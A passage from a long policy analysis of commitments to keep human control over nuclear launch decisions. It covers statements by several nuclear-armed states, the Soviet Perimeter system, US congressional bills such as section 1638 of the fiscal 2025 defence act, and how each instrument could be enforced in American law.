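In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice or enforce it. Such discussions could now take place in two forums that exist at least formally, the bilateral AI dialogue and the three-way nuclear dialogue. The nuclear dialogue has no timetable, and Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi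 and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### China's white paper

China made its most considered unilateral statement in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation. In a sentence quoted by the Arms Control Association, China calls it essential that people bear "the ultimate responsibility" and keep control of "all relevant weapons systems", so that nobody can use them without authorisation.

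Unlike the Lima affirmation, the white paper's sentence applies to the weapons as well as the decision to use them, which brings it closer to covering the execution of that decision. But "relevant" limits the commitment without defining its scope, much as "critical" does in the allied texts. The sentence doesn't specify that nuclear weapons are among the relevant systems, though in a white paper on arms control they presumably are.

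The stated purpose, preventing unauthorised actions, covers only stopping a weapon from firing when nobody has ordered it to. It does not cover a false warning that persuades a leader to order a launch, because that launch is authorised. The phrase "ultimate responsibility" does little to address this danger, since a leader can take responsibility for an attack after relying entirely on a program's assessment.

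These gaps will matter more as China's forces grow. Ozimek cites a 2025 Pentagon assessment that projects 1,000 Chinese warheads by the end of the decade.

### Russia's two texts

Russia has made no joint affirmation like the one at Lima. It has set out its position in two documents, which the Arms Control Association quotes in unofficial machine translation, so it is risky to read much into individual words.

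In December 2024 Russia sent the United Nations a comment on military AI in general. It considers human control over weapons "with AI technologies" to be "an important constraint" and holds the human decision-maker responsible for using force. Russia also opposes putting several popular terms into international agreements, including "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement", arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The complaint has some merit, since the allied pledges don't define "control" or "involvement" either. But a government that rejects every available term without proposing its own definitions keeps a great deal of freedom.

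In its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, Russia claims to ensure that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. The report does not define "human involvement", a term Russia had objected to using in agreements less than two years earlier.

Russia's reference to the field of nuclear weapons is broad and could cover warning and execution as well as the launch decision. The phrase "decisive role" is weaker, because human judgement can be decisive overall while machines perform whole stages alone. Russia also describes its current practice without promising to continue it.

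### Perimeter

This wording is hardest to apply to Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built so that its forces could retaliate even if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. Most public knowledge of it comes from retired Soviet officers and designers who talked to Western researchers after the Cold War, not from official documents, so the details may be unreliable.

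The basic facts about Perimeter are fairly well established. The Soviet Union tested the system in 1984 and put it on duty in 1985. It uses command rockets, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast launch orders in flight to the surviving forces. In 2011 General Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's strategic missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty.

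How a launch would come about is less certain. The best-known account comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems and spoke to the journalist David Hoffman for Hoffman's 2009 book The Dead Hand. As Yarynich described it, the leadership would first have to activate the system in a crisis. The system would then use sensors to check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and test whether its links to the military leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, the power to launch would pass to a small team of officers in a deep bunker, who would make the final choice. Hoffman also reports that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version, without officers, but did not build it.

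No public document establishes that Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, would fire by itself, as popular accounts often say, or that Russia has since added AI to it, as some suppose. Russian politicians have a reason to leave the matter vague, because automatic retaliation that nobody could call off is a frightening deterrent. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to Dead Hand in July 2025 during a public quarrel with Trump.

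If Yarynich was right and the arrangement hasn't changed, Perimeter can satisfy most of Russia's 2026 wording, because officers take part and their judgement decides whether to launch. The promised oversight by the highest leaders is harder to show, since the system exists for the case where those leaders are dead. Russia would have to argue that they exercised oversight in advance by activating the system, which predelegates the launch decision to the officers.

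If the bunker were instead empty, Russia could still claim that human judgement had played the decisive role when the president switched the system on. That claim would be harder to make under the allied formula, which also covers execution. Russia's 2024 comment would not rule out such a system, because it concerns only weapons with AI technologies, and a 1980s system of sensors, timers and radio links need not contain any. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding also leaves out systems without AI.

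### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India's statement is the shortest. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The word "will" makes this a promise about the future, and "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could cover raising the alert level, moving warheads or stopping a war, as well as launching. But the statement does not cover the information used to make those decisions or the steps that carry them out.

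In its submission to the same UN process as Russia's comment, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", a principle it "supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". Pakistan does not promise to follow the principle, though a government that urges it on others would find it hard to justify not following it. Pakistan also endorsed the Seoul text, which supports human control over informing and executing such decisions. India and Pakistan have both supported human control, but separately and in different terms. Russia refuses to accept the phrase Pakistan used, "meaningful human control", in an agreement.

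Israel has made no comparable declaration. It neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and could hardly explain who controls their use without admitting they exist. A commitment meant to cover all nuclear-armed states would have to let Israel accept it without that admission, perhaps by addressing every state instead of listing those with arsenals.

By contrast, a North Korean law of September 2022 calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The same law otherwise gives the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. It doesn't specify whether an automatic strike would be carried out by officers with standing orders to fire or by a technical system like the one people imagine Perimeter to be.

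## What Congress has proposed and enacted

The American pledge of 2022 was declared policy, which a president can drop without Congress. Since 2023, some members of Congress have tried to write human control of nuclear launches into law. They first proposed a separate bill, then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. One clause has become law, section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, and it is much weaker than the original bill. The Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA contains a stronger clause, but Congress had not finished that act by mid-November 2026.

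### The Block Nuclear Launch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* in the House on 26 April 2023, with the Democrat Don Beyer and the Republican Ken Buck. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a Senate version on 1 May with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. The operative clauses of the two bills differ only in minor wording.

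The bill would have barred federal spending on the use of "an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or "to select or engage targets for the purposes of launching a nuclear weapon". The bar would have been permanent because it covered money "for any fiscal year".

Unlike the 2022 pledges, the bill defines its main terms. An "autonomous weapons system" is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons, as in effect on the day of enactment, so the Pentagon could not loosen the statute later by rewriting the directive. "Meaningful human control" means human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and of "the time, location, and manner of use". The bill does not define what counts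 as control, so it is unclear whether an officer who approves a program's target list in two minutes would meet the requirement.

The word "time" is the most important part of the definition. A president who ordered automatic retaliation in advance could choose the targets and weapons, but sensors would determine the moment of launch, so no human would control the time of use. However, the prohibition applies only to autonomous weapons systems, and a government lawyer could argue that a machine that fires a fixed plan at prearranged targets doesn't "select" anything and therefore falls outside the bill.

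The ban on target selection has a similar weakness. It seems aimed at software that picks targets for the president's strike options, but the directive's definition covers only systems that both select and engage targets. The ban probably wouldn't cover a planning program that only drew up the list, even though the sponsors wrote "select or engage". The bill is even less likely to cover warning software. If a program wrongly rated an attack as certain and the president ordered a launch because of it, nobody would have broken this law.

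The sponsors knew about broader wording, since the bill's introductory findings quote the Nuclear Posture Review's pledge on "informing and executing" the president's decisions and the similar line in the American draft declaration of February 2023. They also included a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion with no binding effect, that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But they left "informing" out of the ban on funding. It is probably easier to forbid spending on a kind of weapon than on a way of advising someone.

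LegiScan's entry for the act (2023) lists 21 Democratic and five Republican sponsors in the House. It shows no action after the House referred the bill to its Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees.

### Attempts to attach it to a defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, so a provision added to it has a better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. In late June 2023 Lieu drafted an amendment to the House text of the fiscal 2024 NDAA, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), and submitted it to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor. The amendment dropped the funding bar and instead stated that the defence secretary "shall ensure that meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon".

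This version was shorter than the original bill and stronger in one way. Lieu kept the definition of meaningful human control but applied it to any "weapon system", autonomous or not. A human would have had to control the time of every nuclear launch, so no one could have avoided the requirement by arguing that a machine firing a fixed plan doesn't select targets. Kasperowicz (2023), in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*, described the proposal as bipartisan.

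On 10 July Lieu submitted a revised version that kept the duty but left out the definition of meaningful human control. The Pentagon could then have decided what the term meant. The revision comes with no explanation, but Lieu may have thought a single sentence would attract fewer objections.

In the Senate, Markey filed more than a dozen amendments to the same year's NDAA, including one based on the Block Nuclear Launch Act, his office told Fox News. Lieu tried again in September with the defence appropriations bill, which provides the money that the NDAA only authorises. His one-sentence *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (2023) would have barred using that act's funds "to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control". It didn't define "meaningful human control" either, and covered only that act's money, not every fiscal year's.

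None of these proposals appears to have become law. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that campaigned for section 1638, said there were "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems" before that section (Encode, *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*).

### Section 1638

In 2024 the supporters tried a softer measure, a statement of policy, which declares American policy without requiring or forbidding a particular act. Markey, Sanders, Warren and Martin Heinrich submitted one as an amendment to the Senate's fiscal 2025 NDAA (Congressional Record, 23 July 2024). The amendment would have made it national policy to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

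The amendment's wording nearly matches the sentence in the Posture Review, but it omits the phrase "in all cases" and the reference to ending nuclear use. It would have put the 2022 pledge into law, including its coverage of warning and briefing. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which left it available for a later vote but did not adopt it.

The House version of the bill included a related clause, section 1627. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2024) describes it as a declaration of policy to keep a "human in the loop" for critical nuclear weapons decisions, and reports no similar provision in the Senate version. The negotiators who merged the two bills kept the House clause but replaced "human in the loop" with "positive human actions". The House passed the merged bill 281 to 140, and the Senate passed it 85 to 14 on 18 December 2024.

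The enacted text is in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Its heading is "Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence to support strategic deterrence", but only subsection (a) fits that description. Subsection (b) is a statement of policy. It provides that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and names three ways in which that could happen:

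- through "the functionality of weapons systems";
- through "the validation of communications from command authorities", or checking that an order is genuine;
- through "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons.

Subsection (b) puts a principle of human action into American law for the first time, although the section's heading suggests that it only states an opinion. The subsection's "should not" is weaker than the "shall ensure" in Lieu's amendment, and Congress made no official responsible for compliance.

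The third safeguard covers only execution. Section 1638 is written on the assumption that the president makes the decision, but it does not require a human to make it. Encode went further in its announcement, claiming that the policy keeps "final authorization" of nuclear use under human control. Supporters probably intended this, and a president's authorisation does come before any execution, but the negotiators did not include that requirement in the text.

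As a standard for execution, "positive human actions" has some advantages over "in the loop" because it requires a person to do something. An arrangement in which missiles fire unless an officer cancels the launch would violate the policy. But Congress didn't specify how many people must act. The Pentagon could replace nine of the ten launch officers in a missile squadron with software, leave one to turn a key, and still claim to follow the policy.

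Congress did not protect the human role in informing the president. Subsection (a) lists "early warning networks" and planning among the areas where AI "presents opportunities", though it adds that "particular care must be taken" not to make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. Encode also described the policy as allowing AI in early warning. If the House clause followed the 2022 formula, as Markey's amendment did, the negotiators removed "informing" as well as "in the loop", which would be a much bigger change than replacing one phrase with another.

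The section is also limited to AI. An automatic launch system built from timers, sensors and fixed rules could remove people from execution without any "use of artificial intelligence", so the Pentagon could deploy one without departing from the text of subsection (b). The 2022 pledges avoided this problem because they don't mention AI.

By contrast, the fiscal 2026 NDAA shows that Congress can write firm, lasting rules about nuclear forces. For years, Congress had forbidden the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 intercontinental missiles, renewing the ban in each annual act. Section 1632 of the 2026 act moved the requirement into Title 10 of the US Code, the permanent collection of laws on the armed forces, according to FAS's *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*.

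It is less clear whether the 2026 act changed anything on AI and launch decisions. In June 2026 the trade publication MeriTalk still described the rule against removing humans from nuclear decisions as Pentagon policy that a new bill would make law. This suggests the act contained no binding prohibition, though it could have added another statement of policy.

### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress returned to human control of nuclear launch during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had objected to the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous lethal weapons. Most of the resulting bills focus on those two uses and address nuclear launch more briefly. Democrats introduced nearly all of them, whereas the 2023 bill also had Republican sponsors.

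Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March. MeriTalk reports that it would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to authorise nuclear launches. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* summarises S. 4113, which appears to be the same bill, but describes it as barring the Pentagon from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The president authorises a launch and the crews execute it, so a ban that covers only execution could in theory let a program make the decision as long as officers carried it out. Including "detonation" is useful under either wording, because aircraft drop some nuclear bombs instead of launching them.

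Kirsten Gillibrand of New York followed on 2 June with the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill includes a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. This ban revives the other half of the 2023 funding bar. Depending on its definitions, it would also cover the planning software that the older bill probably did not. MeriTalk reports that the act would also require senior Pentagon officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI.

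Adam Schiff of California introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act on 8 June. Among other things, it would prohibit "removing humans from decisions involving nuclear weapons employment", according to MeriTalk's summary. That wording could include a decision to stop using nuclear weapons, which the Posture Review covers and most of the other proposals omit. But it requires only that someone remain involved, so it would not prevent a program from choosing a strike option while an adviser watched.

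Accounts of the bill from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia focus on human responsibility for the use of force in general and mention no separate nuclear clause. The last and most consequential proposal came from Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Chris Coons, his counterpart on the defence appropriations subcommittee. They introduced their bill on 8 June, two days before the committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA. The Republican majority accepted the text into the draft, along with substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill.

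### The Senate committee's text

The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's draft would categorically prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Association traces the idea to Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck. The new clause most closely resembles the non-binding part of their bill, which gives the opinion that AI should not make a launch decision. The committee turned that opinion into a prohibition and dropped the bill's ban on target selection.

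The draft is stronger in form than section 1638 because it forbids something. It also protects the decision itself, which the 2024 negotiators left implicit, and it covers autonomy as well as AI, so a government could not avoid it by using older technology. However, it may not protect the steps after the decision, as section 1638 does, depending on what "initiate" means. If the president initiates a launch by giving the order, software could handle everything from the order to the missile. If the crews initiate it by turning their keys, the clause covers that step too.

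"Decision" can also be read two ways. The narrow reading bars a machine from making the choice. The broader one would also bar using AI to help a person choose, which would exclude AI from threat assessments and strike briefings. The narrow reading is much more likely, because the committee elsewhere urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and Congress endorsed AI in early warning only two years ago.

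The lack of a targeting clause matters because the president depends on the strike options that Strategic Command prepares. Under the committee's text, a program could choose the targets, match weapons to them and rank the resulting options, and the president would make the only decision the text protects. He could reject the whole list, but he would have little time to find out what the program had left off it.

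Other parts of the draft would require the Pentagon to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" in its use of autonomous weapons and AI, give operators a way to intervene or shut a system down, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It is unclear whether these rules would cover software used to plan nuclear strikes. The phrase about human judgment comes from Directive 3000.09 and has never been clearly defined, so its meaning would remain uncertain in the statute.

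The committee approved the whole bill by 18 votes to 9 (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The vote is a poor measure of support for the nuclear clause, since Kelly himself voted no, objecting to the bill's $1.15 trillion price and to the war with Iran.

| Measure | Verb | What it covers | Definition of human control | Status |
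|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch Act, 2023 | No funds "may be obligated or expended" | Launching, or selecting or engaging targets, with an autonomous weapon outside human control | Control of targets and of time, location and manner of use | No action after referral to committee |
| Lieu's NDAA amendment, 2023 | "shall ensure" | Launching any nuclear weapon | Same in the June version, none in the July version | Apparently not enacted |
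| Lieu's appropriations amendment, 2023 | No funds "may be used" | Launching without meaningful human control | None | Apparently not enacted |
| Markey's NDAA amendment, 2024 | "It is the policy" | Informing and executing the president's decisions | None | Not adopted |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 NDAA | "should not compromise" | Nuclear safeguards, including human action in execution | None | Law since December 2024 |
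| Slotkin's bill, 2026 | Prohibits | Authorising or executing a launch (accounts differ) | None reported | Introduced in March |
| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | Restricts | Nuclear deployment and targeting | None reported | Introduced on 2 June |
| Schiff's bill, 2026 | Prohibits | Removing humans from decisions on nuclear use | None reported | Introduced on 8 June |
| Senate committee text, fiscal 2027 NDAA | Prohibits | A "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" | None reported | Unfinished in mid-November 2026 |

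Only Markey's 2024 amendment plainly covers the people who assess a warning and brief the president, and it was a statement of policy. Nobody seems to have proposed a binding rule for that stage.

### The administration and the House

On 5 June 2026, days before the Senate committee finished its draft, Trump signed a memorandum directing the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer think the committee's general rules on autonomous weapons would effectively override the memorandum by preserving human involvement in the use of force. The administration therefore has a reason to resist the wider package.

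The administration's view of the nuclear clause is harder to establish. It restated the pledge of human control in May 2026, and the clause would forbid something no American official has publicly proposed. The clause would also still allow AI to assist with warning, planning and targeting. If the White House does object, it would most likely argue that Congress should not legislate on how a president reaches a nuclear decision.

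Whether the House bill, H.R. 8800, contains a matching clause is unconfirmed. The House Armed Services Committee passed its draft around midnight on 4 June after a day of debate on about 900 amendments, several of them on nuclear issues (Salem, 2026, *House NDAA passes nuclear amendments, rejects Garamendi’s and others*). Coons and Reed introduced their bill four days later, so the committee cannot have taken the clause from it. Any House equivalent would have to come from another proposal or a later floor amendment.

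In 2024 only one chamber's version of the NDAA had a clause on human control, and the negotiators kept it in a different form. If the House bill has no such clause this time, the negotiators will again be working with a clause from only one chamber, the Senate.

The full Senate had not voted on the clause either. On 23 July senators withdrew a motion to begin debating their NDAA, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate still had only its committee's version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

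### After the midterm elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November 2026, but the outgoing Republican-controlled Congress sits until 3 January 2027. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, published on 17 November 2026, describes the NDAA's future as uncertain. The hardest dispute was over total defence spending, and the next hardest was over whether Congress should respond to possible new military action against Iran. Nuclear launch decisions were not among the main obstacles, so the clause could fail with the rest of the bill over unrelated disputes.

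The NDAA had also become tied to the defence appropriations bill. Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told reporters he expected the two to "get resolved at the same time" because the administration had asked for such a large increase, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

An appropriations bill could include a funding ban like the one Lieu proposed in 2023. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists drones, missile defence, space systems and munitions as the main items in the Senate's version, and does not mention nuclear launch decisions. Legal 500 saw a growing risk that Congress would fund the Pentagon for the whole year through a continuing resolution. This kind of stopgap law generally extends the previous year's funding and conditions, so it would be poorly suited to adding a new restriction.

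If Congress does not pass the NDAA before 3 January, both chambers' bills will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again. The clause might then have better prospects because, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee. He would then oversee the next draft. Coons may leave the defence appropriations subcommittee to lead the Foreign Relations Committee. Trump would still be president, so the new majorities would need his signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto.

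## Who could enforce each commitment in American law

A commitment binds American officials only if somebody else can stop them from breaking it or punish them afterwards. Nobody can do either for most of the commitments made since 2022. The president can drop the Lima affirmation, the joint working paper and the Posture Review without asking anyone. Congress enacted section 1638, but it contains no order that an official could disobey. The table lists the instruments roughly from weakest to strongest, based on how much power each gives to people the president doesn't control.

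| Instrument | Who can change it | By what procedure | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | The president | He stops repeating it | The other government may protest |
| Working paper | The president, for the United States | A new statement, or silence | Criticism from allies and treaty members |
| Posture review | The president and the defence secretary | A new review, or a decision to disregard the old one | Questions from Congress |
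| Presidential or departmental directive | The president, or the department's leaders for their own directives | A signature, in secret if they wish | Discipline for subordinates |
| Statement of policy in a statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over his veto | A new statute | No penalty, but grounds for objection |
| Funding bar | The same | A new statute; a bar in a yearly act can also lapse | The spending is illegal, and officials risk discipline or prosecution |
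| Outright prohibition | The same | A new statute | The act is illegal, and so is an order to commit it |
| Treaty | In practice the president, by withdrawing | Notice to the other parties | A breach of international law; the effect at home depends on the text |

A treaty also binds the United States towards other governments, but under domestic law a president can abandon it more easily than a statute. Although two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Donald Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. When members of Congress challenged Jimmy Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case. If a treaty required human control of nuclear launch decisions, Congress could make that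 commitment harder for a president to abandon by enacting the same rule as a statute.

Directives have more force in daily practice than their place in the table suggests. Outsiders normally cannot enforce them in court, but officials follow them because the people who issue them also control their careers. A directive requiring an officer to send every launch order would probably stop more bad software than section 1638 does, but a senior official could replace it by signing a new one.

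It can be hard to tell whether a government has acted on the weakest instruments, which are at the top of the table. Congress can oversee political commitments that need no Senate vote, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, found it unclear whether the United States and China had taken any steps in line with their 2024 statement.

### What a policy clause does

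Section 1638 contains a sense of Congress and a statement of policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, sense of Congress provisions "merely express the opinion of Congress" and have no formal effect on public policy, even in an enacted statute. Courts agree, and in 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a Hmong veteran's claim to food stamps that relied on a sense of Congress about veterans like him.

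A statement of policy ranks slightly higher but still doesn't require anyone to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation*, a guide to reading statutes, lists declarations of policy beside sense of Congress provisions, under the heading "Prefatory Statements". Judges may use a declaration of policy to interpret an ambiguous command that accompanies it, but section 1638 contains no such command.

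In practice, a statement of policy like section 1638 affects officials who want to avoid trouble. Davis (2013) explains in *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* that agencies monitor sense of Congress clauses as an early sign that Congress may change the law if they don't respond, and that foreign governments study them for shifts in American priorities. A statement of policy should carry at least as much weight. A Pentagon lawyer could cite section 1638 in a memo against a dubious program, and a senator could read it aloud to a witness, but neither could use it to force the program to stop.

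### The ban on low-yield warheads

In 1993 Congress included both a statement of policy and a command on a nuclear subject in a defence act. That provision is a useful precedent for a binding rule on launch software.

Section 1638 states a policy but, unlike section 3136 of the fiscal 1994 NDAA, does not prohibit an official from acting against it. Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse wrote section 3136 after the Energy Department, which designs and builds American warheads, began studying a very small nuclear weapon for destroying bunkers, which American forces had struggled to do in Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War. The House Armed Services Committee objected that such weapons would "blur the distinction between conventional and nuclear conflict". *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives*, a 2004 Congressional Research Service report, reproduces the text of section 3136. Subsection (a) made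 it American policy not to conduct research and development that could lead to the production of a new nuclear weapon with a yield below five kilotons, a third of the Hiroshima bomb's. Subsection (b) provided that the energy secretary "may not" conduct such research and development.

The ban was a command that the department's lawyers could apply. In March 1999 its general counsel advised the weapons office that the ban appeared to cover any action that could result in such a weapon, unless one of the statute's exemptions applied, and that each case was "highly fact dependent". Her reading raised doubts about whether the department could even help the Pentagon study ways to attack buried targets, and Congress had to authorise that limited research separately. By 2003 the Bush administration was complaining that the ban had a "chilling effect" on weapons scientists. The administration wanted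 to end the ban, so it had a motive to exaggerate, but its complaint and the lawyers' caution suggest that the ban changed behaviour.

It is much less clear that the ban prevented a weapon. The United States had designed no new warhead since the 1980s and had stopped nuclear testing in 1992. George Miller, a former head of nuclear weapons work at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, observed that most low-yield designs that would substantially reduce unintended damage had yields above five kilotons, so the ban did not cover them.

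The House voted 362 to 53 in 2002 to permit research while still forbidding development, but the negotiators dropped the change. A year later the administration asked for outright repeal, and Congress agreed. Bush signed the act on 24 November 2003, according to Arms Control Today's *Congress Authorizes New Weapons Research*, ending the ban after almost ten years. Only the armed services committees handled the request, not the appropriations committees, because the ban involved no money.

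Congress kept some control because the repealing act still required specific authorisation before engineering work on a low-yield weapon could begin. The Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads* (2018) describes a wider rule that the energy secretary must specifically request money for any new or modified warhead, whatever its yield. A 2002 law had also required a separate budget line for each weapon that reached development engineering, so that the energy department could not hide it in a larger programme.

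The first Trump administration had to ask Congress openly for money to develop a low-yield version of a submarine warhead. Congress agreed to the fiscal 2019 request, which included $65 million for the work, according to Arms Control Today's *Congress Funds Low-Yield Nuclear Warhead*. The same year's defence act essentially kept the rule that Congress must authorise design work beyond early planning, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 30*.

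The prohibition lasted until a president and both chambers of Congress wanted to end it, but the duty to ask remained in force. That duty is more modest and depends on how its terms are defined, because an administration can argue that a change to an existing warhead isn't a "modification" under the law. The Pentagon could make the same argument about a software update.

### Congress's money and the president's command

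Spratt and Furse's ban restricted what the government could develop. Congress has less certain authority to tell a president how to use weapons he already has. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, maintain a navy, make rules for the forces and decide what the government may spend, but it makes the president commander in chief. *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan 2017), a legal memorandum for members of Congress, sets out both sides of the argument over bills that would have required a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike.

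Supporters of presidential authority argue that choosing a weapon during a war is a battlefield decision. Congress could not order the president to move a unit from one hill to another, and they argue that it likewise cannot forbid him to use a particular weapon in the arsenal. The Justice Department went further after the attacks of September 2001, advising that the method and timing of a military response to terrorism "are for the President alone", though many scholars reject that reading. The president's claim is strongest when the country is under attack. In 1863 the Supreme Court upheld Abraham Lincoln's blockade of southern ports because a president must meet force with force without waiting for a statute. However, Congress had not forbidden the blockade.

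Defenders of Congress's power reply that if Congress can refuse a weapon altogether, it must also be able to set conditions on its use. They can cite an 1804 case in which the Supreme Court held that a wartime seizure of a ship had gone beyond what Congress allowed, even though the president might have had the power if Congress had been silent. In a 1952 case on the seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when a president defies a statute, because he then needs a power that belongs to him alone. Later courts have adopted Jackson's opinion. Mulligan found no case in which a court had struck down an act of Congress for intruding on the president's conduct of military operations.

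The Senate argued over the same point in 1972, when J. William Fulbright proposed to forbid the first use of nuclear weapons without congressional approval. Senator Jacob Javits accepted that Congress could keep a weapon out of the arsenal, but doubted that it could "instruct the President as to whether, when, or how" to use a weapon it had allowed. The Senate rejected the proposal by 68 votes to 10. According to DiPippa's *Nuclear Weapons, the War Powers, and the Constitution*, in November 2017 a congressional committee considered limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons on his own for the first time in over forty years.

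Javits's distinction helps the supporters of human control. A ban on buying or installing software that sends launch orders by itself restricts the arsenal's equipment and leaves the president as free as before to order a strike. A rule that AI may not make the launch decision, like the one in the Senate committee's draft, also takes no choice away from him, and he might welcome it as protection for his authority. A law that stopped him from ordering automatic retaliation in advance would be a harder case, because his lawyers could call it a restriction on the method and timing of defence.

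A binding rule on "informing" might also weaken the president's authority over the military. Mulligan notes that a duty to consult cabinet members before a strike might do so, and a law requiring the president to hear an officer's assessment of a warning would be open to the same objection. Congress could reduce the risk by regulating the warning centre's staff and equipment but not the president's own conversations.

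### Signing statements and the Antideficiency Act

A president who doubts that a clause is constitutional rarely vetoes a whole defence bill over it. He can instead sign the bill and issue a signing statement, a written comment in which he may say that he will treat the clause as advice or interpret it in a way that preserves his powers as commander in chief. The statement does not change the law, but it shows his subordinates how he expects them to act. If no court hears a case, his interpretation may be the only one they ever apply.

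Funding bars give those officials a reason to hesitate, because violating one breaches the Antideficiency Act. The act prohibits officials from spending more than Congress has made available, and when Congress bars spending for a purpose, the amount available is zero. An agency that breaks the rule must report the breach to the president and Congress. The official responsible can be suspended or dismissed and, for a knowing and wilful breach, can face a fine and up to two years in prison. However, the Justice Department, which the president directs, decides whether to prosecute.

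Barack Obama's release of prisoners from Guantánamo Bay tested these rules. Congress had barred the Pentagon from spending money on such transfers unless it gave thirty days' notice. When Obama signed the defence act that required the notice, he wrote that its limits on transfers could in some circumstances violate the separation of powers. In May 2014 his administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners for a captured American soldier without giving the notice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon had broken the Antideficiency Act. Nobody was prosecuted. The funding bar led to a public finding that the Pentagon had broken the law, which a policy clause could not have done, but the finding came after the exchange.

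Whether the Antideficiency Act applies to a funding bar may also depend on which kind of law contains it. The Justice Department has said the Act covers funding bars only when they appear in appropriations laws, while the Government Accountability Office also applies it to those in other statutes. A ban like the one Lieu offered for the 2023 defence appropriations bill would be covered under either interpretation, but Congress would have to renew it every year. To get both permanence and penalties, Congress could put a prohibition in permanent law and repeat it each year as a condition on appropriations.

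### Why courts seldom decide

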